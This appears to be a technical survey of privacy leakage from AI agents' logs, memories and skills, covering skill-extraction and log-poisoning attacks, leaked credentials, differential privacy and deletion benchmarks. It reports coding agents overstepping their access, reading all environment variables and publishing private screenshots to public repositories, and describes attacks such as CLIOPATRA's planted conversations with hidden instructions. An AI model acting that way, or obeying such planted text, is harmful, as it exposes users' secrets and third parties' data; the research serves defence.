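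The SigLeak attack starts from a short public description of what the agent does. A model writes six varied tasks that require many decisions, and the attacker gives each one to the agent twice, the second time with an instruction not to use any skills. Another model compares the two logs. The differences probably come from the hidden skill, so the model turns those that recur into instructions for a copy. The attacker then repeats the process with up to six more tasks, aimed at behaviour the copy does not yet cover. The requests look like ordinary work and never ask for the skill, so a filter for suspicious questions would not catch them. The attacker doesn't need to know the correct answers to the tasks.

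Across five kinds of task, agents with the copied skill succeeded 6.88 percentage points more often, on average, than agents with the skill switched off. The copies resembled the originals more closely overall than copies made by the other methods, which included asking the agent directly for its instructions. Higher success doesn't prove that a copy contains a particular secret, since a model might find another method that works equally well. Whether the copy contains the secret may not matter much to a provider who sells the results of a skill.

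*Daydreaming* (2026), which presents a later attack of this kind, distinguishes attackers by what they can see. Some can compare runs with and without the skill, some see the log of each run, and others see only the output. SigLeak relies on comparing runs, so a provider could weaken it by ignoring requests to switch a skill off. An attacker might get around this by running the same model elsewhere without the skill.

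### Rewriting logs before release

Providers also publish logs, or give them to customers and auditors, to explain what an agent did. *RedAct* (Xu, He and Fung, 2026) rewrites these logs before release. A model reads the private skill and lists what the owner needs to protect, such as formulas, thresholds, tool choices and ways of checking results. A person removes duplicates from the list. Another model then replaces the steps that reveal these items with general descriptions, while keeping the final answer, the evidence of tool use and the order of events.

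The experiment covered 75 long professional tasks and six combinations of model and agent software. An outsider tried to benefit from the logs in three ways: by extracting a skill from them, by having several agents develop one from successes and failures, and by giving an agent similar logs as examples. The table shows the average share of steps completed correctly.

| What the agent had | All tasks | Hard tasks |
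|---|---|---|
| No skill | 68.0% | 51.3% |
| The original private skill | 76.5% | 63.5% |
| Skill extracted from raw logs | 73.5% | 57.8% |
| Skill extracted from rewritten logs | 67.5% | 56.1% |
| Skill developed by several agents from raw logs | 73.7% | 61.8% |
| Skill developed by several agents from rewritten logs | 66.3% | 49.9% |
| Raw logs as examples | 71.8% | 58.1% |
| Rewritten logs as examples | 65.5% | 49.4% |

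Raw logs gave the outsider 45% to 67% of the original skill's benefit. For instance, the skill developed by several agents added 5.7 points out of a possible 8.5. With rewritten logs, the outsider did slightly worse than with no skill.

Hard tasks were an exception to the average. On these tasks, a skill extracted from raw logs added 6.5 points and one extracted from rewritten logs added 4.8, about three-quarters as much. This figure is less certain because only 17 of the tasks were hard, but a private procedure is most valuable on such tasks.

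A log can also reveal a secret without helping anyone complete the task. For example, a competitor may gain from learning a single threshold. The rewriting left 29.4% of the protected items in the logs. With Claude Opus 4.6, what the outsider derived from the rewritten logs still contained between 14.1% and 21.1% of the protected information. The rewriting worked much better when the model had a list of what to protect. Without the list, a skill extracted from the rewritten logs kept 51.6% of the original's benefit.

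Rewriting logs to remove secrets also makes them less useful for oversight. Xu and colleagues report that the rewritten logs kept between 91.0% and 96.6% of the audit evidence they measured, such as final answers, tool names and required fields. An auditor could therefore check which tools the agent used and what it delivered, but would find it harder to check the agent's judgment. Suppose a company's rule is to refer every loan above £50,000 to a human, but the agent applies a limit of £500,000. A rewritten log might record only that the agent compared the loan with the limit, which would hide the mistake along with the confidential figure.

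RedAct can also insert harmless extra actions into some of the released logs, such as an additional check of the computer's settings. If someone trains a model on the logs, the model may learn the habit, and the logs' owner can test for it with a particular phrase. When the actions were inserted at fixed points, the test detected such training in 93.6% to 100% of runs, with false alarms in at most 1.9%. When the actions depended on an earlier error or tool result, it detected the training in only 16.4% to 32.2%. The insertions create a different problem for auditors, because the marked logs include steps that the agent never took.

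A company can avoid much of the conflict by keeping the original logs for trusted auditors and releasing only rewritten ones, though it must then protect the originals. This doesn't help customers who watch a hosted agent work, because they need to see its actions as they happen to stop a mistake in time. Xu and colleagues tested their rewriting only on finished logs.

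## Passwords and business data saved by coding agents

Coding agents have already leaked real companies' data. They usually run on a developer's computer with the developer's permissions, so they can open any file the developer can. Software projects often contain passwords and keys.

### Ten sessions of reading everything

In November 2026, TechRadar reported that a coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all of the computer's environment variables instead (Udinmwen, 2026, *'I leaked secrets'*). Environment variables are named settings that a computer passes to its programs, and developers often keep passwords in them. Over ten sessions, the assistant repeatedly read entire configuration files and exposed live production passwords and HR tokens.

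When an agent reads a file that contains passwords, its software sends the contents to the model's provider, unless the model runs on the company's own machines. If the assistant also keeps transcripts, as Claude Code does, ten sessions that read the file would leave the same passwords in ten more files on disk, where other programs running under the developer's account could read them. The incident is evidence of what agents read and log, but it doesn't show that secrets pass into a memory or skill.

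The assistant itself admitted the leak, but this is weaker evidence than the session logs because a model can misdescribe its own past actions. Udinmwen also points out that agents lack institutional memory and ignore past warnings. A remembered rule such as "read only the setting you need" might have prevented some of the later exposure.

The blogger Roleke put realistic fake secrets into six software projects and asked several coding agents to look around and help with the setup. Every agent leaked at least one secret from each project on every run. In one project, Canvas, the agents leaked only about one secret per run although it contained several, perhaps because the secrets were spread over several files. The request encouraged the agents to open configuration files, so the result is weak evidence of how often they leak secrets during other work.

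### Passwords in settings, instructions and skills

A secret can also be saved in a file that remains after the session ends. Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a shell command, which is a typed instruction to the operating system. TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* reports that when a developer answers "Yes, and don't ask again," Claude Code saves the approval in a settings file. If the command contained a database password, the saved approval can contain it too. A developer who later uploads the whole project to a public repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site, publishes the password with it.

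*The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) reports that the security company Apiiro searched public repositories and found 2,539 such secrets in 1,994 of them. They included database passwords, API keys and SSH credentials, which give remote access to a computer. *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (InfoQ, 2026) reports 1,122 secrets in local settings files and another 1,160 in older versions of projects, shared settings files and agents' chat transcripts. These add up to 2,282 rather than 2,539, so the articles must use different counting methods or categories. Neither total shows how often secrets leak, because the 1,994 repositories are only those in which Apiiro found secrets.

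A saved approval is a very simple derived artifact, because the software copies a command from the run into a rule for later sessions without a model condensing it. The transcripts in the repositories are ordinary logs. The figure of 1,160 combines transcripts with settings and old versions, so it doesn't show how many secrets leaked through logs alone.

Developers also type secrets into agents' files themselves. Radware's *The New .env* searched public GitHub projects for the instruction files that tell coding agents a project's rules, and found hundreds of projects with a live password or key in one of these files. Some were keys to Google Gemini, OpenAI and cloud databases holding real data. People wrote these files, so they are neither execution logs nor something an agent learned. Similarly, *Dynamic Agent Skills* reports credential leaks in about 3% of published skills, but these could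 equally have come from the skills' authors or from execution logs.

Secrets in ordinary code are far more common. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) reports that the security company GitGuardian counted nearly 29 million secrets exposed on public GitHub in 2025, more than 10,000 times Apiiro's total. AI-assisted code changes leaked secrets at twice the rate of changes by human developers. This does not show that agents copied secrets from their logs or memories, since an agent can also write a password straight into a program.

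### Screenshots for the reviewer

Agents can also expose business data in images, which is not included in counts of passwords. *PixelLeak*, a September 2026 report by the security company Glow, describes more than 13,000 internal images that developers at over 300 organisations published openly on GitHub. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) gives the exact number of organisations in its title.

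The leaks began when developers asked agents to change how a program looked and attach before-and-after screenshots for a colleague to review. People can attach images to a review through GitHub's website, but coding agents work through text commands and could not use that feature. Many agents instead put the screenshots in a public repository, where anyone could see them.

Glow reproduced this with Claude Code running Anthropic's Opus 5 model. The agent recognised that the project was private and reasoned that GitHub would not display images from a private repository to reviewers. It then created a public repository for the screenshots without considering who else could see them.

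The published screenshots from one manufacturer showed a utility company's billing records, and those from a financial firm included a withdrawal screen for a named institutional client. In 93% of cases, the images were in a repository under an employee's own username, so a company that checked only its official GitHub account would have missed them. Developers at around a third of the affected organisations used gitshot, an open-source program for posting review images. In some of the bigger organisations, the agent had found gitshot on its own.

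In most cases, the agent published the images directly, without using a derived artifact. At one software vendor, however, agents began publishing screenshots in early July, and within a week more than a dozen had saved the method as a skill to use on every development task. They then uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, with written summaries of features still weeks or months from release.

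The skill spread the leak even though it contained the publishing procedure and not the leaked screenshots. A check of the skill file for names, passwords or customer details could have found nothing wrong. To catch the problem, a reviewer would have had to work out what an agent following the instructions would do.

### Two million bait prompts

Agents' logs are also exposed outside the developer's computer. A coding agent's software usually resends much of the session's history to the model at each step, so a single request can contain most of the log. Any company that handles the request can read and copy it.

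HD Moore, chief research officer of the security company Dragos, describes in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026) how the company tested what happens to such requests. Between July and November 2026, Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts containing canaries, which were links and credentials that no legitimate system had a reason to use. Some were working keys to empty accounts on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, with full logging of their use (KBY Technologies, *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*). Each secret appeared in only one request, so any use of it showed Dragos which prompt someone had read and which route it had taken.

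Dragos found that attackers were stealing data from three inference providers, companies that run AI models for other businesses. None knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, attackers took every request sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October, and those requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that the attackers tested some keys within hours, looked for stored files and other secrets, and tried to create new users to keep their access.

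Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model processed them. Dragos concludes that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived. KBY Technologies notes that this is an interpretation, not a confirmed cause. If Dragos is right, deleting the provider's stored logs could not have prevented the theft. In the other two breaches, some stolen requests carried a Zero Data Retention flag, which is supposed to prevent a provider from storing the prompt.

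Other companies and individuals obtained prompts without breaking in. Sellers on an AI marketplace offered models at the lowest prices and logged the requests they received. One person in France took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them. An unnamed Chinese AI lab opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. It did the same for about two-thirds of the prompts marked for no data collection or zero retention.

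An opened link doesn't by itself prove that anyone stored the prompt, because an automated system might open it while processing the request. Stronger evidence came twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, when someone posted its link in a workplace chat and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had access to a stored copy of the full prompt.

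OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many providers, responded by removing three providers and withdrawing 125 model connections from its zero-retention option. Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named the providers, so the three that OpenRouter removed may not be the three that attackers breached. OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers also copied real customers' requests, because the providers handled those requests alongside the bait. The study concerns prompts copied in transit and request logs kept by the companies that received the prompts. It found no leak through a memory or skill.

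### Five controls and their gaps

Scanning for secrets works best before the agent sends anything to a model. Developers can do this with a hook, a small program that the agent's software runs at a fixed point regardless of the model's output. Prismor's *Your AI Agent Remembers Your Secrets* (2026) describes hooks that redact keys and tokens before they enter an agent's permanent records. A scan just before publication can keep a password off GitHub, but the model's provider may already have it. The security company Endor Labs points out that removing a secret afterwards is harder because it stays in a project's older versions after someone deletes it from the current one.

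Scanners recognise some keys by their fixed format, but a password can be any string of characters. Khan and K S had high confidence in fewer than a sixth of the matches in their coding logs, so blocking every match would interrupt developers often, while blocking only the clearest could miss real secrets. Most scanners also read text but not images. In *ScreenLeak*, Beaumont (2026) calls removing personal data the bottleneck in research on agents that operate computers, because their screenshots are full of names, customer identifiers and keys. If an agent were fixing a visual problem in the clinic's booking software, a screenshot could show Ruth Adler's name beside her dialysis appointments.

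Credentials that expire quickly are useless to a thief who finds them in an old log, but not to one who uses them within seconds. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes attackers who stole 53 canary AWS credentials from decoy servers and tried to use each one within ten seconds. These thefts did not involve agent logs, but they show that a key valid for even one minute can be useful to an attacker. An attacker may also use that minute to create a new account, as the thief in the Dragos study tried to do, so a short-lived key needs narrow permissions as well. Expiry does not protect billing records or product plans.

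Developers can also give the agent a reference to a secret instead of its value. The agent might write a command containing the name PAYROLL_PASSWORD, and another program would insert the password when the command runs. The log and any saved approval would then contain only the name. Typed placeholders protect personal details in a similar way. But a reference doesn't protect the secret if the agent can look up its value. The assistant in the November incident, for example, read the environment variables, where developers often keep such values. A command may also print the password in an error message, which then enters the log.

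The secret therefore has to be kept where the agent cannot read it. Docker, which sells sandboxes (isolated environments for agents), observes that a coding agent running outside one has access to the developer's files and credentials. Knostic, another vendor, argues that agents cannot reliably enforce restrictions on themselves, so an instruction not to open a password file is weaker than a sandbox that doesn't contain the file. *AI Insider Threat* (McDaniel, 2026) recommends sandboxes alongside hooks and careful handling of credentials. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets.

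Limits on what agents can read would not have stopped PixelLeak, because the agents needed to see the screens they were changing. The harm came from posting the images in public repositories. A company would also have to restrict what agents can publish, for instance by preventing them from creating public repositories. It would then need to give them a private way to show images to reviewers, since the agents turned to public repositories for lack of one.

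Keeping logs for a shorter time reduces what a later thief can find, although some companies are legally required to keep them. Shorter retention doesn't protect requests that an attacker copies on arrival or transcripts that a developer has already uploaded. Retention agreements are also limited, because a prompt may pass through several companies on its way to a model. McDaniel (2026) warns in *Dragos Canary Study* that a privacy flag binds only the first company.

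## Patterns extracted from many users' logs, and differential privacy

Companies that run AI services also study their users' logs in bulk to learn which tasks people bring to an agent and where the agent fails. They publish some of the results as statistics and short descriptions of common uses. These results may reveal something about an individual user, even though each one covers many people.

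### From conversations to common uses

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) presents a system of the same name that Anthropic built to study how people use its assistant, Claude. The system takes a sample of conversations and extracts "facets" from each, such as the language, the number of turns and what the user asked for. Ordinary software counts the turns, and a small model summarises the request, with an instruction to leave out private details. Clio then converts the summaries into embeddings and groups similar ones with k-means, a standard algorithm that places a chosen number of centres among the embeddings and assigns each embedding to the nearest centre.

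Clio then drops every group that has too few conversations or too few different accounts. A larger model, instructed to leave out private details, reads a sample of summaries from each remaining group, along with some from neighbouring groups for contrast, and writes a title and a two-sentence description. Another model call rates each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those with the lowest ratings. If hundreds of clinics used the same scheduling agent, Ruth Adler's appointment might end up in a group called "Reschedule medical appointments". Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

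Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations whose topics they knew, and it recovered the right category 94% of the time. In a privacy audit of 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final descriptions. They defined private information broadly, including anything that could identify a business of 15 people or a village of 100. This is good evidence that ordinary conversations rarely leak through Clio, but nobody in that sample was trying to cause a leak. They said a formal privacy guarantee would be difficult because Clio produces free text.

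Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* says Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations. The 2024 paper describes one exception, a feature that lets authorised staff, such as safety investigators, open example conversations from a group.

The system is now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations. METR's conversations came from Claude Code, so the method now also covers agent logs. The teams received only the group descriptions and counts, which Anthropic later published.

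According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the company's staff read every group description before sharing it. Anthropic also gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify someone from the results. They identified nobody, but they did link one group to a popular open-source project because the description echoed the project's wording. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

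Readers can sometimes work out a number that the minimum was supposed to hide. In Anthropic's example, 70 conversations in a group of 100 show low frustration and 29 show medium, so the remaining one must show high frustration. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy violation unless it reveals something about an identifiable person or organisation.

### Forty-nine planted conversations

A minimum group size protects people only if the other members of the group are real. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) attacked a local copy of Clio by adding fake members. The attacker wanted to learn a particular person's disease and already knew the person's age, gender and at least one symptom, and had a list of possible diseases.

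Suppose Clio drops every group with fewer than 50 conversations. The attacker writes 49 conversations that resemble the target's and hides instructions in them for the models in the pipeline to reveal the disease. Clio then publishes a description of the group only if the target's conversation joins it and brings the total to 50. The rule therefore helps the attacker, who can infer that any published description of the group covers the target's conversation.

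The researchers mixed invented medical conversations with 1,000 real ones from a public collection. When Clio ran on Claude models, an attacker who knew one symptom named the right disease in 34 of 100 cases by simple text search, and in 39 by having a model read the descriptions. A model that guessed from the age, gender and symptom alone was right in 22. An attacker who answered only when the matching description named a disease gave 17 answers, all correct.

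The attack worked less often on larger samples because the fake conversations were less likely to be grouped with the target's conversation. The cautious attacker's answers were still always right, but with five known symptoms it succeeded in 26% of cases among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000.

Across four families of models, Clio's privacy check accepted all 163 descriptions from which the attacker had extracted a disease, and gave more than half of them the top rating. The auditing model's stated reasons were that the descriptions contained no names and that age and gender were common information. In a test closer to coding agents' logs, the attack recovered API keys from 56 of 100 invented conversations, although those conversations included instructions for the assistant to keep the key exactly as written.

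Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. It announces the sampling period only after a study, so the attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing when or what to target. The fake conversations would also have to be selected by random sampling and pass human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people who know them, could learn a study's design in advance. They also show that the attacker can disguise the published description as a harmless request about writing a paper.

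Random sampling is probably the strongest of these protections. If Anthropic sampled one conversation in a thousand, an attacker would have to plant about 49,000 conversations to expect 49 in the sample. The target's own conversation would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being sampled, however many the attacker planted. Clio also requires a minimum number of accounts, whereas the researchers' copy counted only conversations.

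An attack on a chosen person therefore looks impractical in Anthropic's current studies, but this depends on the amount of traffic and on what the attacker knows. Raising the minimum from 50 to 500 would make the attack harder but not impossible, because the attacker would need to get 499 fake conversations into the sample instead of 49.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much a result can reveal about whether any one record was in the data. The limit holds even if an attacker wrote all the other records.

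Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. Let *M* be a randomised procedure, such as a program that counts records and adds random noise. Let *x* and *x*′ be two datasets that are identical except that one has an extra record. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *E*,

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> · Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + δ.

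Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. If ε is 0, the record makes no difference. If ε is 0.5, the record can make a result at most e<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 1.65, times as likely. Delta (δ) is a small amount by which the probability may exceed that limit, often around one in 100,000, and some methods don't need it.

Suppose somebody thinks there is a 50% chance that Adler's record is in the clinic's data. After seeing a result with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, they can be at most 62% sure, whatever else they know.

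A simple way to get this guarantee is to add noise to a count. Suppose 12 records mention dialysis if Adler's is included, and 11 if it isn't. The program adds a random whole number *z*, chosen with probability proportional to e<sup>−ε|*z*|</sup>. To publish 13, it must add 1 if Adler's record is included and 2 if it isn't. With ε = 0.5, adding 1 is 1.65 times as likely as adding 2. For every other published number, the probabilities with and without Adler's record also differ by a factor of 1.65.

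Clio's fixed minimum gives no such guarantee. With 49 fake conversations in place, the group appears if and only if the target's conversation joins it. No finite ε allows one conversation to change a result from impossible to certain. A noisy count would sometimes show a group of 49 and sometimes hide a group of 50, so the group's appearance would be much weaker evidence that the target's conversation was in it.

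Differential privacy does not prevent all harmful conclusions about a person. If the clinic's data show that dialysis patients rarely take evening appointments, a reader who knows about Adler's dialysis can infer that she probably rarely takes them either. The guarantee allows this because the reader could have learned the same pattern without her record.

### The cost of noise in Urania

Liu and colleagues at Google built Urania to do what Clio does, but with a formal privacy guarantee. Like Clio, it turns conversations into embeddings, but it finds the centres of the groups with a differentially private version of k-means. It adds noise to the size of each group and skips groups whose noisy size is too small. For a sample of conversations in each remaining group, a model chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most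 frequent keywords.

Another model writes the group's description from those keywords alone. It is not given any conversations, so an instruction hidden in one cannot make it copy out a secret. The description has the same privacy guarantee as the keywords because of the post-processing property of differential privacy, which means that further work on a protected result cannot weaken its protection unless it uses the private data again.

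Each step that reads the private data adds to the total ε. The main experiments used an ε of 1 for the keyword list, 1 for the group sizes, and varying amounts for the clustering and the keyword counts. The table gives the resulting total and the share of topics from a simplified, unprotected version of Clio that Urania recovered.

| Researchers' name for the setting | Total ε | Topics recovered |
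|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No limit | 90.7% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72.3% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46.1% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27.1% |
| High privacy | 5 | 7.8% |

Even the "high privacy" setting allows one conversation to make a result about 148 times as likely (e<sup>5</sup>), and it loses more than 90% of the topics. A major cause of this loss is the private clustering, which produced about 3,700 groups in the "very low" setting and about 300 in the "high" one. Rare uses are the easiest to lose this way, although they may be the ones a safety team most wants to find.

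A model that compared the two kinds of description chose Urania's in 62% to 70% of cases. This is weak evidence of quality, because both kinds scored below 1.4 out of 5 when the model rated them separately. When someone asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, Urania placed the conversation under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", possibly because "Russian" was not on the keyword list.

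To measure leakage, the researchers tried to tell from the descriptions whether a dataset of 100 conversations included a particular medical one. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a case with the conversation than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The AUC was 0.53 for Urania and 0.58 for the unprotected version. Since the attack barely worked on the unprotected version, the test provides little evidence of how well Urania would resist a better attack.

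In a harder test, Annamalai and colleagues ran their attack on Urania with its keyword list set to the possible diseases. With ε = 25, the cautious attacker's answers were right 15% to 51% of the time, depending on the models, compared with 100% against Clio. With ε = 50, they were right 58% to 100% of the time. Both ε values are much larger than careful designers would choose, and the results at ε = 50 show that a system can be differentially private and still protect very little.

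Actual leakage can also be lower than ε allows. *Canaries in the Bank* (Aketi, Ullah and Gade, 2026) tested Private Evolution, a method in which users' devices vote for the made-up texts most similar to their own data and a server sees only noisy totals. The guarantee was ε = 1.695. The best attack using ordinary text showed leakage of 0.68, while attacks using random strings reached 1.11. A stronger attack might find more, so designers can rely on the guarantee but not on the lower measurements.

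Google has since used Urania on real conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) applies it to requests to create or edit images with the company's Nano Banana model. Researchers are looking for better methods, and *SHIP* (2026) uses an extended version of Urania as one of its baselines.

### One fact in eight records

Urania's guarantee protects one conversation, but people usually have many. Agents make this problem worse by repeating facts in their own logs and memories. Adler's dialysis may appear in the receptionist's request, the agent's notes, a tool result, a session summary and several later bookings.

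Lin and colleagues explain how to convert a guarantee for one record into one for a fact that appears in *k* records. Removing the fact takes *k* single-record changes, and each can multiply the probability of a result by up to e<sup>ε</sup>. Together they can multiply it by up to e<sup>*k*ε</sup>, so ε becomes *k*ε. If Adler's dialysis appears in eight records, an ε of 0.5 becomes 4, and the limit on the probability ratio rises from about 1.65 to about 54.6. Someone who was 50% sure of the fact beforehand could then become 98% sure instead of 62%.

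Delta grows even faster, to δ(1 + e<sup>ε</sup> + e<sup>2ε</sup> + … + e<sup>(*k*−1)ε</sup>), which is about 83 times its original value in this example.

This conversion gives the worst case for any method with the original guarantee. A developer can do better by designing the method to protect the whole fact from the start, for instance by counting each patient only once, but the software must then recognise which records concern the same patient. If it can't, limiting the total ε to 0.5 would mean giving each of the eight records an ε of about 0.06, which requires roughly eight times as much noise in a simple count.

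Splitting the logs does not solve the problem either. If a developer analyses two separate sets of records with ε = 0.5 each, the total ε for any one record is still 0.5, because the record is in only one set. But a fact that appears in both sets is exposed to both analyses, and the privacy losses add up.

Private Evolution protects users instead of records by limiting each user's total contribution before it adds noise. This works well when each person's data is in their own account, but Adler has no account with the clinic's agent. If the receptionist, the physiotherapist and the manager each have logs that mention her, a guarantee for one user covers only part of the system's data about her. In an agent with a single user, protecting that user's whole history would leave the agent almost nothing to learn.

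The post-processing rule also determines when a skill inherits a guarantee. Suppose the clinic calculates a differentially private estimate of how often evening bookings fail, and a model combines it with the published opening hours to write a skill that offers daytime slots first. The skill inherits the estimate's guarantee because the model used only the estimate and public information. It loses the guarantee if the model adds an example from Adler's log, or if the developer tests several drafts on the private logs and keeps the best, since the choice then depends on those logs. Audits of skill patches check the finished text for leaked details, so they would not detect that a skill had been chosen this way.

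### Protecting a fact across a whole conversation

*DP-MemView* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) protects a fact about a person instead of a single record. In the paper's example, a meal-planning app asks a user's agent for advice. The agent never says that the user has diabetes, but the app can infer this after enough suggestions that avoid raising blood sugar. The privacy guarantee therefore has to cover everything the app receives throughout the conversation.

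Their system, DP-MemView, never shows the user's memories to the model that writes the answers. A trusted program reads the memories and chooses a "view", a general instruction such as "give blood-sugar-conscious advice", from a public list that is the same for everyone. It gives each view *v* a score *u*(*v*) for how well it suits the request and the memories, and then chooses at random with

Pr[*v*] ∝ exp(ε*u*(*v*) / 2Δ),

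where Δ is the most that changing the protected memories could alter any score. Better views are more likely, but the program sometimes picks a poor one, so no single choice proves what the memories contain.

The designer lists every memory that might reveal each protected fact. For example, memories 1, 2 and 3 might point to diabetes, and memories 3, 4 and 5 to debt. If the program reads memories 2 and 3, it counts the privacy loss against both facts. Each fact has a total privacy budget, and once another choice would exceed it, the program uses a generic view that does not depend on the memories.

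The researchers tested this on pairs of synthetic memory stores that differed only in one protected fact. They sent the same 16 requests to both stores, and a trained classifier, the auditor, tried to tell from the answers which store had the fact. Another model scored from 0 to 1 how well the answers used relevant facts. The table shows the results with the small model Qwen2.5-7B and a total ε of 2 for each fact.

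| What the answering model received | Auditor's AUC | Use of relevant facts |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected memories | 0.842 | 0.521 |
| Only memories for that type of task | 0.832 | 0.524 |
| Memories with typed placeholders | 0.500 | 0.386 |
| A generic view, without memories | 0.500 | 0.426 |
| Views chosen by DP-MemView | 0.490 | 0.506 |

Limiting the memories to those relevant to the task hardly hindered the auditor, because the relevant memories were the revealing ones. Typed placeholders stopped the auditor completely, but the resulting answers used relevant facts less well than answers written without any memory. The placeholders also hid every difference between the two stores, which is unrealistic because a real detector would miss some. DP-MemView kept the auditor at the level of guessing with little loss of usefulness. The auditor's AUC was 0.490 and 0.535 with two other models,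 and between 0.535 and 0.563 on memories adapted from public texts.

Some of the usefulness may come from the ready-made views rather than the memories. Cutting the total ε from 4 to 1 barely changed the usefulness score (0.513 and 0.508), although the memories could then have much less influence on the choice. The budget also runs out quickly. Each choice used two-thirds of a unit, so a total of 2 covered only three of the eight requests, out of 16, that concerned the protected fact. After that, the agent answered as if it had no memory of the fact. Without the cap, the total ε reached 5.33 after 16 requests and the AUC rose to 0.599.

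The guarantee depends on the random choice. When the program always picked the best-scoring view, the AUC rose to 0.754 and no finite ε applied. The guarantee also fails if a memory reveals a fact but the designer leaves it off that fact's list. It does not cover agents that search the contents of their memories to decide which to read, as EHRAgent and RAP do, unless the search is itself private. According to Lin and colleagues, an agent that keeps reorganising its memory would need a new analysis.

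Differential privacy does not remove the conflict in Lin and colleagues' booking example, where hiding one patient's restriction means denying evening slots to everyone. If an evening request has zero probability with the restriction in memory, its probability without the restriction can be at most δ, which in practice is close to zero.

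## Deleting a log record while its summaries survive

Differential privacy helps only if a developer builds it in before the agent learns from its logs. Otherwise, anyone who wants to remove a private fact has to do so afterwards. If the clinic deletes the log record that mentions Ruth Adler's dialysis, a session summary made from that record may still contain the phrase "dialysis rules out evenings".

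### One agent that saw the secret and one that never did

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tested how often an agent still reveals a secret after its software has deleted the original record. Each test used two copies of the same agent and an invented user with a secret code. The user told one copy the code. The software then combined all the agent's records into a summary and deleted the record that contained the code. The other copy went through the same steps but received a neutral message instead of the code. The researchers then asked both copies for the code.

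A model might name the right code without ever having seen it, by guessing or by picking up hints from the user's other records. Since both copies had the same model, background records and questions, guesses and hints would help them equally. The researchers therefore subtracted one recovery rate from the other:

ΔRec = Rec<sub>exposed</sub> − Rec<sub>never exposed</sub>.

The result is the share of recoveries that the deleted message caused.

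With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, a single direct question recovered the code for 68% of 200 users. It recovered 64% in a second set of 200 that used different templates and vocabulary. Agents that had never seen the codes revealed none. Deletion worked when the memory held only raw records, so the leak came from the summary.

The average of about two-thirds combines very different results. The first set contained four kinds of secret, with 50 users each. The model revealed 48 of the 50 codes that appeared in a single record, 38 of the 50 that appeared in several records, and all 50 that came with related clues. It revealed none of the 50 codes that were split across separate records.

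Follow-up questions added little, since 3,081 of the 3,088 recoveries across all questioning strategies came from the first question. Strategies trained by reinforcement learning did no better than a fixed script.

### Rebuilding a code from its parts

Despite the zero for scattered codes, splitting a secret does not protect it if the model knows how the parts fit together, as Saleh and colleagues found in another experiment. Each code consisted of a region, a word and a number. The memory held these as three separate labelled entries, and a public rule gave their order. None of the 1,248 memory states that the models read contained the complete code.

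Three small models, Qwen, Mistral and Phi-3, still reconstructed between 62% and 99% of the codes, depending on the model and the test set. The control agents again revealed none. When the memory left out the number, no model produced a complete code, but each still revealed the region in at least 69 of 104 cases. Searching the memory for the complete code would have found nothing in either version.

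Many agents similarly split information when they extract facts from a conversation. If the clinic's agent stores "patient 114: Ruth Adler" and "patient 114: dialysis" as separate facts, deleting the original sentence leaves everything needed to rebuild it.

### Revealing, saving and recalling

If an agent reveals a secret after its record is deleted, the secret may also return to the agent's memory, because agents save parts of their conversations. Saleh and colleagues therefore measured three outcomes separately. Reconstruction means a questioner obtains the exact code. Write-back means the memory accepts the recovered code as a new record. Recall means the agent gives the code in a new session, without access to the earlier conversation.

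They compared ordinary deletion with two other measures. An exact-text filter keeps a protected fingerprint of the deleted code and rejects any new record that matches it. Closure deletion uses lineage, the record of which sources each derived artifact came from. It deletes every summary that drew on the deleted record and rebuilds each one from the remaining sources. The table shows the results for Qwen, with the first set of users before the slash and the second after it.

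| Measure | Reconstruction | Write-back | Recall in a fresh session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the source record | 73.5% / 74.5% | 73.5% / 74.5% | 51.0% / 66.5% |
| The same, with the exact-text filter | 73.5% / 74.5% | 0% / 0% | 68.0% / 63.5% |
| Closure deletion | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

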